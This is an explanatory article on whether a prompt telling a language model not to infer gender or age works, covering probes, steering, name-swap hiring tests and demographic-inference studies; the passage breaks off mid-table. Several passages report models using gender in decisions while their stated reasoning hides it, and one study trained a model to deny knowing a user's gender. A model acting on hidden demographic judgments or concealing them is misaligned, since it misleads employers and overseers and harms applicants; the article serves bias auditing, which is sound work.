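# Can a prompt instruction stop a language model from inferring gender or age?

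## Representing, inferring, saying and using a person's gender or age

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far, and produces an answer by repeating that step. Companies use such models to screen job applications, score essays and advise customers. In most of that work, a person's gender or age should not matter, but the text usually reveals both. People who write the instructions for these systems (the prompt) therefore often add a sentence such as "do not infer gender or age". This sentence is easy to add to any prompt, but its effect is harder to determine, because "infer" covers several distinct events inside the program, and an instruction could prevent one of them without affecting the rest.

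Suppose an employer uses a model to score job applications from 1 to 10, with a prompt that includes the sentence "do not infer gender or age". One application lists a degree from 1989 and ends "Kind regards, Maria". The name and the date are cues, meaning text from which a reader can guess something about the writer. The name suggests a woman, and the date suggests someone in their late fifties.

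### From the name to the score

Software first splits the application into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) shows that, in the vocabularies of several models, some first names have their own token and others are split into pieces. "Maria" may therefore be one token in one model and two in another.

The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, 5,120 of them in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. A stack of layers then revises the list step by step. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic, which at this level is addition:

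activation after a layer = activation before it + attention result + feed-forward result

An activation (or hidden state) is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. Each layer adds its result to a running total at each token position, called the residual stream. Attention moves information between positions. At each token, it takes a weighted mix of information from only that position and earlier ones. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Over many layers, information from "Maria" can reach the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the score. There the model converts the final activation into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If "7" has the highest logit, 7 is the most likely score.

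The sequence contains no special step for working out who the applicant is. The name can affect the score only by changing these lists of numbers. The same is true of the instruction, which is also made of tokens.

### Decodable, concluded, stated, used

Gender can enter this computation in four ways that are easily confused. It is *decodable* when someone inspecting the activations can recover it from them better than chance, whether or not the model does anything with it. It is *concluded* when the activations represent an answer ("this applicant is a woman"), not just information from which an observer could infer one. It is *stated* when the model's response mentions it, even just by using the word "she". It is *used* when the score would have been different if the cue had indicated a different gender.

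The hardest distinction to draw is between what can be decoded from a model's activations and what the model has concluded. A model converts "Maria" and "Mario" into different numbers before its first layer runs, and anyone with a list of women's names can sort the two without a language model. The accuracy a classifier reaches from the words alone is the text-only floor, and a classifier that reads the activations reveals little about the model unless it beats that floor. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* offers a helpful criterion, under which a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can be wrong. Men can be named Maria, as the novelist Erich Maria Remarque was. If an applicant who signs as Maria is a man, there is no error in his signature,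 but a model whose activations mark him as female has made one. Most work on gender in language models uses a looser standard and calls any activation pattern that varies with a property a representation of it.

Researchers often test whether a model has inferred someone's gender or age by asking it. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) asked four open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters whether a person with a given first name is male or female, and compared the logits of the two words. The models leaned towards one gender to varying degrees, and for ambiguous names the leaning shifted with the job in the sentence. But asking can prompt an inference that the model would not have made while scoring. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) could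 read a user's gender from the internal state of Llama-2-Chat-13B with 94% accuracy after adding the words "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation. Without any added words, accuracy at the end of the user's message was still 91% for gender, and it was 96% for age group. Language models wrote these conversations while playing users of a set gender or age, which probably makes the cues plainer than in real conversations.

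A model may also decline to draw a conclusion. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested open models of 8 to 36 billion parameters on résumés without names. The models picked a specific ethnic group even when the cues were faint, and their success rates on the faintest cues ranged from 9% to 69%. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) saw more restraint with one group. When given résumés written to suggest a White applicant, four models mostly answered that they could not tell.

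A model can infer a person's gender without revealing it in its answer. Its comments on Maria's application might say "the applicant" throughout while its activations strongly indicate "woman". In an extreme case of this, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, to give advice that fits a user of one gender and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Tools that read the middle layers still helped an auditor recover the gender. Because the researchers trained the model to conceal what it knew, the experiment proves only that a model's inference can differ from what it says.

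A model can also state a person's gender without using it. For example, it may write "she has led two teams" about Maria, yet give her application and an identical one from Mario the same score of 7. Keita and colleagues found something close to this for race. When asked, four models named the intended group for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic résumés in at least 98.5% of answers, yet the effect of race on the salaries that models estimated varied from one model to the next. For gender, by contrast, the male version of a résumé received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

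A model's activations can also contain information that doesn't affect its output. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, added "Sign off as" and a man's or woman's name to requests for emails and letters. A classifier could identify the gender of the name from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B with 72% accuracy, but the name had virtually no effect on the length, complexity or style of the generated text. These two results may come from different models, because the paper attributes its behavioural results to GPT-4 unless it specifies another model. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured both internal changes and output in the same three open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Mentioning a user's race or gender shifted an internal measure of the user's expertise, though the paper is inconsistent about how firm these shifts are,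 and the reading level of the answers hardly changed. Similarly, when a model gives a score from 1 to 10, the logit of "7" can be slightly lower for someone named Maria and still be the highest, which leaves the score unchanged if the model picks the most likely token.

A model doesn't have to do each of these four things to do the next. It can use gender without stating it, which is the worst combination for an employer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) changed only the gender cues in résumés and found that several models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, invited women more often, by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. The study counted a case only if the model's written reasoning cited gender as a reason in at most 30% of the decisions that flipped. Grok 4.1 Fast cited gender too often to qualify.

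Read literally, "do not infer gender or age" is aimed at the conclusion. What the employer presumably cares about is the score.

### Two texts that differ only in the name

To find out whether the model uses gender, a tester can check what it does when only the name changes. The tester copies Maria's application, changes the signature to "Mario", and submits both under the same prompt. The design comes from field experiments in which researchers sent matched applications to real employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies it to language models with 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for 6,006 job advertisements. The profiles in each pair have the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differ only in whether the name is distinctively Black or distinctively White.

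The average difference over many pairs is the group gap. For yes-or-no decisions, only pairs with different decisions contribute to it. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the model invites Maria and rejects Mario 60 times, does the reverse 20 times, and treats the two alike in the remaining 920. The gap is (60 − 20) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points in Maria's favour. Arcuschin and colleagues then use McNemar's test to check whether a split as uneven as 60 to 20 could easily occur by chance if each differing pair were equally likely to favour Maria or Mario.

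A gap between the male and female versions can have causes other than gender. Keita and colleagues list the number of tokens in a name, the template, its wording, edits unrelated to demographics, and randomness, since identical requests can return different outputs. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) therefore also swaps names within a group, one White woman's name for another's. If replacing Maria with Anna changes the score as much as replacing it with Mario, the model is sensitive to names in general. The two versions must also be identical apart from gender. In the main comparison by Keita and colleagues, the male and female versions differed in descriptive words ("decisive" against "empathetic") as well as in name, title and pronouns. Where those last three had a detectable effect, they accounted for only a third to three fifths of the salary gap.

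Age is harder to change on its own. Changing the year of Maria's degree from 1989 to 2015 makes her seem younger, but it also removes 26 years of possible experience, which the employer may legitimately want to count.

A tester also can't tell from a gap between the answers for Maria and Mario whether Maria lost or Mario gained. To find out, the tester needs a blind baseline, which is the same model's answer with the cue removed from the text.

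### Instruments for looking inside

Paired tests need only the model's answers, but the other tools need access to its activations. Researchers therefore mostly use those tools on open-weight models, which are smaller than the leading commercial ones.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as gender, from a model's activations, using examples whose correct labels are already known. A good probe score shows that gender can be decoded from the activations. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the usual caution that this is a correlation and does not show whether the information affects the output.

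A *direction* is a line through the space of possible activations along which a property varies. Researchers commonly find one by averaging the activations for each of two groups and subtracting one average from the other.

*Steering* means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how the output changes. Chen and colleagues steered Llama-2-Chat-13B towards "male" or "female", and its answers to questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event changed to match in 93% of 30 cases.

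*Erasure* removes or neutralises a direction so that a probe can no longer read the property from it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) uses a mild form that moves every activation along the gender direction to the midpoint between the male and female averages.

### What the instruction might do

Adding the sentence to Maria's prompt could have any of six results. The table covers the case where, without the sentence, gender can be decoded near the point where the model outputs the score, Maria and Mario receive different scores, and the answer sometimes mentions gender.

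| Result | Probe on the activations near the score | Gap between Maria and Mario | Gender in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Fails, even after fresh training | Closes | Disappears |
| Weakening | Reads gender less reliably | Probably shrinks | May remain |
| Re-encoding in another form | Old probe fails, a newly trained one succeeds | May remain | May remain |
| Blocking before the output | Succeeds | Closes | Usually disappears |
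| Silence only | Succeeds | Remains | Disappears |
| No effect | Succeeds | Remains | Remains |

Determining which row applies takes at least four runs, with each name tested both with and without the instruction. The instruction's effect is the gap between the names without it minus the gap with it. A tester who runs only the version with the instruction and finds no gap learns little, because there may have been no gap without it either.

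Removal is the hardest result to establish, because it rests on a failure to find something. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) points out that a model can hold several copies of the same information, with the probe relying on one copy and the model on another. Training a new probe on activations from the run with the instruction catches the simpler cases, where the information is still present but encoded differently. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a model cannot use a property unless it is extractable from the activations in some form, though a given probe may miss that form. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that some activations in image models flipped the model's prediction when swapped, even though probes recovered little from them. The gap in scores is therefore a second check, since if the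 probe fails but Maria and Mario still receive different scores, the probe probably missed something.

The difference in scores closes whether the instruction removes gender from the activations or blocks its route to the score. The probe distinguishes the two cases, and steering, which pushes the activations along the gender direction, offers a further test. If the instruction removed gender but left the later computation unchanged, steering should bring the difference back. If the instruction blocks the route, steering before the block should affect the scores much less than it does without the instruction.

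An employer is most likely to think the instruction has worked when the model stops mentioning gender but still uses it. Anyone who checks by reading the comments on Maria's application will find nothing wrong, because they no longer mention her gender. Karvonen and Marks found this problem with hiring prompts that already warned against discrimination. The models' decisions differed by race and gender, but their written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds. The employer can detect the problem only by comparing the decision on Maria's application with the decision on the second application, from Mario.

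## What names and writing style reveal about a person

Besides Maria's name, the hobbies, languages and phrasing in her application may suggest a gender or an age, so an instruction not to infer either would have to cover all of these cues. Researchers usually measure how much such cues reveal by explicitly asking a model to guess, so the results show what it can infer when asked.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine language models to infer eight attributes, including sex, age, location and income, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was right 85.5% of the time overall, 97.8% for sex and 78.3% for age. It inferred that one user lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make there. The researchers then ran the comments through commercial anonymisation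 software, which deleted places, ages, dates and similar details. GPT-4 still identified location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%.

These figures apply only to people whose comments revealed something about them. The researchers had no survey answers from the Reddit users, so they read the comments and labelled whatever they could tell. They had picked the forums because people tend to reveal personal details there, and could label the sex of 311 users but the age of only 149. They then scored the models only on labels they felt quite certain about. The 78.3% for age is therefore how often GPT-4 agreed with a human reader, among the minority of users whose age the reader could tell.

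### What a first name carries

A model learns what a name suggests from the words that appear near it in the training text. "Maria" occurs with "she" far more often than with "he", and a model that has learned this predicts the next word more accurately. Models learn to associate names with race and ethnicity in a similar way. As Dasanaike (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, books and news articles often mention people by name alongside their ethnicity, religion or nationality.

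Bayes' rule gives the best guess that such frequencies allow:

P(woman | Maria) = P(Maria | woman) × P(woman) / P(Maria)

Suppose that half of all applicants are women, and that 99 in every 10,000 women and 1 in every 10,000 men are named Maria. Then 50 in every 10,000 applicants are named Maria, and the probability that an applicant with that name is a woman is (0.0099 × 0.5) / 0.0050, or 99%. The table repeats the calculation for ethnicity and age, also with illustrative numbers.

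| Is the applicant ... | Probability before seeing the name | Marias per 10,000 people in the group | Marias per 10,000 people outside it | Probability after seeing the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a woman? | 50% | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| Hispanic? | 20% | 170 | 20 | 68% |
| over fifty? | 30% | 64 | 44 | 38% |

The same five-letter name is almost enough to determine the applicant's gender, but it gives only moderate evidence of ethnicity and very little of age. A language model doesn't calculate these odds as a separate step, but training pushes its predictions towards similar answers. It learns the frequencies in its training text, which can differ from those in the population. *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models* (AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues, 2024) notes that about 80% of the people in name collections drawn from Wikipedia are men.

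Results for real names follow the order in the table. AlNuaimi and colleagues gave twelve models the full names of 100,000 Florida voters. The models got gender right for 96% to 99% of them and race, in most cases, for 75% to 85%. They did not reliably predict birth year better than guessing 1970 for everyone, which is wrong by 16 years on average. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, was wrong by almost 30 years. First names add substantial information about race beyond what surnames provide. In a Florida sample with four equally large racial groups, Dasanaike found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash got race right for 83% of people given their full names and 70% given only their surnames.

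Some names point to a generation. Silver and McCann (2014), in *How to Tell Someone's Age When All You Know Is Their Name*, calculated that the median living American named Mildred was 78, while the median Madison was no older than 12. But many names stay in use for decades. Joseph has never gone out of fashion in the United States, and *Can the Name Age Calculator guess how old you are?* (2015) cites it as a name that reveals little about age. Names given to both girls and boys are rarer, and even those are usually more common for one sex. *What's in a Name?* (2021) reports that about 11% of names in US birth records appear for both sexes. Parents gave one of them, Avery, to 8,053 girls and 2,098 boys in 2018, so guessing that an Avery born that year is a girl would be right 79% of the time.

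Age also has more possible answers than gender, as researchers usually record them. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, showed GPT-5 only the usernames and display names on 263 profiles from X. It was right about gender for 94% of them and about race for 69%, but it picked the correct one of six age brackets for only 35%, though 77% of its age guesses fell in the correct bracket or an adjacent one. The gender figure is somewhat inflated, because the people who labelled the profiles had also relied partly on first names.

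Small models have also learned which names sound older. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models which of two names better fitted a sentence, such as one about a 45th birthday. Four favoured names popular in the 1980s over names popular in the 2010s. Several of the sentences describe adults, so this preference may be partly correct. Every model also strongly favoured whichever name came first, and this effect was larger than that of the names themselves.

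*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* found that common names are much more likely to have a single token, rather than being split into several. Among names of similar frequency and length, men's names had more than three times the odds of having a single token that women's names had. The study then paired single-token names with split names from the same gender and ethnic group, and the two kinds still produced different internal scores for qualities such as competence. Replacing Maria with Mario can therefore change how the name is split into tokens as well as the gender it suggests.

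### Chat histories without self-descriptions

Without a name, a model must rely on what people write about and how they write it. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this with better labels than the Reddit study had. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age bracket, gender and country. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model from Meta, first discarded every message in which users openly described themselves, for example as a single mother or a 22-year-old student. It then guessed the three attributes from the rest.

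The study reports its results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of the model's "woman" answers that were correct, which was 0.76. Recall is the share of the actual women that it identified, which was only 0.50. F1 is their harmonic mean, so a low value on either pulls it down:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is about 0.6 for women and 0.84 for men. Weighted F1, which averages the two scores in proportion to group size, is 0.76 for the 360 women and 697 men. The table compares the model with XGBoost, a conventional classifier that uses a fixed set of features, and with a majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer.

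| Attribute | Llama-3.3-70B | XGBoost | Majority baseline | Median share of the history needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket (four) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 70% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 5% |
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 5% |

The country result is the least surprising. According to the paper's methods section, the filter targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so city names may have remained. Many Brazilians also revealed their country by writing in Portuguese. For age, the language model hardly improved on XGBoost.

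The last column of the table shows how much of a user's history the model had to read before its guess became correct and stayed correct. It leaves out users for whom that never happened. The smallest portion the researchers tried was 5%, which is still a fair amount of text, because the donated histories held 1.24 million messages in total and 5% of an average one is probably around fifty messages. The median was 5% for men and 20% for women, as one would expect from a model that assumes a user is a man until something suggests otherwise.

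The model's explanations for its guesses fit that reading. It took questions about Linux, software engineering or finance as signs of a man, and contemporary interests as signs of youth. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket. If Maria had signed with an initial and written mostly about databases, a model like this might well have treated her as a young man. An instruction not to infer gender would then have to prevent incorrect guesses as well as correct ones.

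### Résumés without names

Employers who worry about bias often remove names from applications. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could still infer ethnicity and gender from the rest of a résumé. The researchers generated 100 nameless résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore. They then added lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one of two genders, while keeping the qualifications the same. They used the resulting 4,000 versions in hiring tests on 18 models. When they asked models to name the applicant's group, unweighted average F1 scores across the groups ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender.

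To find out which lines were responsible, the researchers removed them one at a time and had Gemini 3 Flash guess again.

| Lines left in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
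| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity. An applicant who lists Mandarin and Hokkien is probably Chinese, and one who lists Tamil is probably Indian. Other lines may also reveal ethnicity, and an entry such as volunteering at a mosque is obviously informative, but the experiment never tested them without languages, which were always removed last. No single type of entry was enough to reveal gender. Activities such as a robotics club, volunteering, and hobbies such as baking or building computers each improved the guess.

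Bayes' rule also shows how weak cues add up. Suppose an application contains three details that are each twice as common among women as among men. If the odds that the applicant is a woman start at 1 to 1, each detail doubles them, to 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and then 8 to 1. The model can then infer that the applicant is a woman with 89% probability, compared with 67% from any one detail alone. These numbers are also illustrative, and they assume that the details are independent. If people who bake also tend to join book clubs, the second hobby adds less than the first. A detail more common among men lowers the odds.

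GPT-5's guesses about X users also became more accurate as it saw more text that the users had written for their own purposes. Its accuracy on age was 35% from the name alone, 44% when Yang and colleagues added the user's short biography, and 51% when they added one post. Two more posts raised it by only one point. Accuracy on race rose from 69% to 80% over the same steps.

The lines Tan and colleagues added also affected the outcome, although no advertisement required them. When the models scored each résumé separately, the versions suggesting a man ranked above those suggesting a woman in all four ethnic groups.

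An employer who tries to delete the revealing details along with the name may miss some, because people are poor at spotting them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which personal attributes a language model could infer from each. The participants did little better than chance. They were then told which attribute the text revealed and asked to rewrite it to hide that attribute, but only 28% of the rewrites worked. Most participants paraphrased, which was the least effective approach. Making details vaguer or more general worked better, but on a résumé that also removes information the employer may need.

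### Ordinary conversations reveal less

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) found much weaker signals of who the writer is in PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to guess seven attributes of the user from a single conversation, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. It beat the majority baseline, which puts everyone in the largest group, on only two attributes: gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). For age it scored 50.5, slightly below the baseline of 52.8. It guessed "male" and "18–34 years old" too often.

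This majority baseline uses the make-up of the dataset, which the model did not know, and it is hard to beat when one group is very large. On ethnicity, for example, Kimi scored 68.4, below the baseline's 73.2 but far above the 25 expected from random guessing. The conversations therefore contained some information about their writers, though much less than the résumés from Singapore did.

One reason for the difference is that researchers choose artificial cues to be recognisable. Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotypes and checked that both people and models could recognise them. On real résumés, most women do not list baking, and some men do. The problem may be worse when a language model writes the test material, because the model reading it has probably learned the same stereotypes. That could explain why Chen and colleagues could read age group so accurately from simulated conversations,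 even though age is the hardest of the main attributes to guess from real text.

The amount and subject of the text also matter. Zaman and Garimella's model had access to months of requests about work, health and family. PRISM participants supplied one conversation at a time, and the researchers had asked for about 60% of those conversations to cover a controversial subject or one related to the participant's values. A job application probably falls in between. It is short but consists almost entirely of facts about one person, and a degree from 1989 is better evidence of age than a long discussion of politics.

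Even where a model can't tell who is writing, its answers can differ between groups. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested three smaller open models by adding questions to the end of existing conversations, such as what salary the user should ask for. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answer better than the user's gender, age or any other personal attribute did. The models suggested higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about looking for a job. Younger people talk about job searches more often, so they received slightly lower suggestions on average. The gaps between groups were at most $571 a year, while suggestions after two individual conversations could differ by $20,000. The researchers also told the models not to base their advice on any characteristic of the user, but this helped only with political questions. A model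 that reacts to the words "job search" can disadvantage younger users without inferring their age, so an instruction not to infer age would not prevent this.

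## What probes find inside a model, and what a probe score proves

Researchers had asked models for most of the guesses described so far. With a probe, they can look for gender or age in a model's activations while the model does another task, such as scoring Maria's application. They need probes to find out whether an instruction removes this information from the activations, but it is easy to read too much or too little into a probe's score.

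### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies every number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(woman) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x values are the activation, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe had learned the weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, with b at zero. The sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so the probe gives a 75% probability that the applicant is a woman. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, the same sum has 5,120 terms. The weights define a direction, and the probe's output depends only on how far along that direction the activation lies.

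To train such a probe, a tester runs a few thousand applications from people of known gender through the model and saves an activation from each. The tester must choose which token position and layer to take it from. One option is the last token of the prompt, which information from the whole application can reach. An activation taken at "Maria" would mostly reveal that the name is Maria. Some researchers instead average the activations of all tokens, which includes the name but dilutes it. For the layer, many researchers train a separate probe on each one and report the best.

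Training then finds the weights that best fit the known genders in, say, 80% of the applications, with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorising. The tester measures accuracy on the other 20%. If applications from women named Maria appear in both parts, the probe can score well by learning that name. A careful tester therefore keeps applications that share a name or a template on the same side of the split.

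### Reading a user's age and gender from Llama-2-Chat-13B

Much of the later work builds on the probes of Chen and colleagues. They needed conversations with users whose attributes were known and found no suitable real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 synthetic conversations. They gave the model a user attribute, such as being male, and told it to make sure the conversation reflected it. They then checked the conversations by having GPT-4 label them. Its labels matched the assigned gender 93% of the time and the assigned age group 88% of the time.

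The probes covered age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The age groups were under 13, 13 to 17, 18 to 64, and over 64. Maria, in her late fifties, would be in the same group as a 22-year-old graduate, so even a perfect age score would not show that a model can distinguish older applicants from younger ones.

Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes. The *reading* probes used the activation after the added words "I think the gender of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute), and reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 at the best layer. The *control* probes used the activation at the end of the user's own message and reached 0.91 to 0.96. Accuracy generally rose from layer to layer, which the researchers took as evidence that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. This evidence is weak because accuracy at the last token should rise anyway, as attention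 needs several layers to bring in the rest of the conversation.

They then used the probes' weights to steer the model. For each attribute they wrote 30 questions and generated two answers to each, one steered towards, say, "female" and the other towards "male". GPT-4 had to identify which was which. It was right for 93% to 100% of questions with weights from the control probes, and for 80% to 93% with weights from the reading probes. In one case, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii before steering, but said there were no direct flights after being steered towards low socioeconomic status.

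The reading probes were slightly more accurate but less effective for steering. The direction that best reveals a user's gender when the model is about to name it apparently differs slightly from the one that shapes an ordinary answer. The direction that shapes ordinary answers is more relevant to an employer, because the model isn't about to name Maria's gender when it scores her application.

### Word counts score almost as high

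Two years later, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated a text-only baseline for these conversations, using a classifier whose only inputs were weighted counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Word and character counts alone | Always guessing the most common group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
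| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the floor. The original test set for gender had 480 conversations, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.92 is about ten conversations.

Garg proposes reporting how much of the available room a probe uses:

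share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, here set to 1. For the gender reading probe, the share is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter. But the floor's margin of error runs from 0.89 to 0.94, so the share could be anywhere from 45% to zero. Because the floor is so close to the ceiling, the calculation is useless, and Garg relies on the raw comparison instead.

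The published scores cannot establish that the language model has a user model, meaning an internal estimate of who the user is. A classifier that only counted words was nearly as accurate, and a probe could have done the same with any activations that preserved enough of the wording.

The floor doesn't rule out a user model either. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written the conversations to reveal the attribute, so a probe would score about 0.94 on this dataset whether or not Llama-2-Chat-13B concluded that a user was a woman. The steering results are better evidence, since word counts cannot explain why the answers changed. They show that the model responds when someone pushes its activations towards "female", but not whether it moves them there itself during an ordinary conversation.

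The word counts partly reflect the style of the model that wrote the conversation. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age and 0.76 for gender. The published 0.94 can't be fairly compared with this 0.76, because Chen and colleagues trained and tested on a mixture of both sources. But a probe trained on one model's conversations and tested on the other's would have much more room to outperform the word counts.

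Other probes easily beat Garg's word-based classifier. Earlier researchers trained probes to tell true number comparisons from false ones, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The word-based classifier scored 0.49 on the translations, which is chance, while the published probes scored 0.97. The wording of the number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish, so the probes must have used information that the model added.

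### Training on plain statements, testing on hints

Training a probe on one kind of cue and testing it on another also works for gender and age. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on short introductions in which users stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and on introductions labelled "no information" that revealed none of these. The probes reached 100% accuracy on all three models tested (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B), which is unsurprising because the text contains the answer.

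The researchers then applied these probes to conversations in which users never described themselves. The simulated user asked six questions about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, chosen to be either neutral or stereotypical of one group. A word-counting classifier trained on the introductions would have had little evidence to use, because a one-sentence introduction saying that the user is Asian doesn't mention miso soup.

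In Gemma, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content and in 7.4% of neutral ones. In Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Yet when the user asked directly "What is my race?" or an equivalent question about another attribute, every model named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Less direct requests sometimes led a model to reveal the stereotyped group. When asked for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

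Stereotyped content could affect the probes' results even after users had said who they were. When users stated their gender and then asked about interests stereotypically linked to another, Llama's probe gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. In Gemma, the probe favoured the stereotyped group over the stated one for some groups, including white and non-binary users.

This is stronger evidence of an inference than the scores on role-played conversations, but it has two weaknesses. Before each reading, the researchers inserted the phrase "I think the race of this user is", or its equivalent, so the probe may have detected a guess that the phrase prompted. The probes also gave odd results on text unlike their training examples. As neutral conversations went on, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" for no apparent reason.

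Neplenbroek and colleagues also used the probes' weights to steer the models. Pushing the activations towards the group a user had stated worked well. At the end of a conversation full of conflicting stereotypes, the model ranked the stated group as the most likely in more than 77% of cases. Pushing towards "no information", which is closer to what an employer wants from "do not infer gender or age", mostly failed, and the answers to indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. It may have failed because the probe learned "no information" from bland greetings, and making an activation look more like a greeting need not remove what the hobbies have added to it.

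In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained gender probes on sentences containing words such as "man" and "woman", then applied them to sentences that mentioned an occupation but no gender. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random example from one group above a random example from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six models, the probes separated occupations dominated by men from those dominated by women with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, with the highest figure from the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B. The test covered only 16 occupations, but the result suggests that the direction for stated gender partly overlaps with occupational stereotypes. If so, the word "nurse" in an application could move the activations towards "woman" even if the employer had removed the applicant's name.

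Probes recover much less from real conversations. In their 2026 study of conversation topics, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B using conversations from people who had reported their own attributes. One of the two datasets held 26,521 English conversations from 1,220 people, about 22 per person. The researchers kept each person's conversations together when they split the data, so that a probe couldn't appear to detect gender by recognising an individual's habits. For most attributes, the Gemma probes beat random guessing and always choosing the largest group, at least in the later layers. But the F1 score, averaged equally over all groups, generally stayed below 0.3.

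These scores are not directly comparable with an accuracy of 0.94, because some attributes had many categories and the groups differed in size. Participants also began three quarters of the conversations with a ready-made opening, such as a request for cafés in Pondicherry, which limits what anyone could learn about them. Even so, the drop fits the earlier point that role-played conversations contain plainer cues than real ones.

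### Phrasing changes the answer and a name does not

A probe that scores above its floor still doesn't show that the model uses the information. Van Koevering and Field tested two kinds of gender cue, phrasing and names, side by side. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style had more of the features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and expressive adjectives, and the other was more direct. They then signed each version with a woman's or a man's name.

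The table shows how easy the resulting job applications were to read, on a standard scale where higher means easier.

| Phrasing of the request | Signed with a woman's name | Signed with a man's name |
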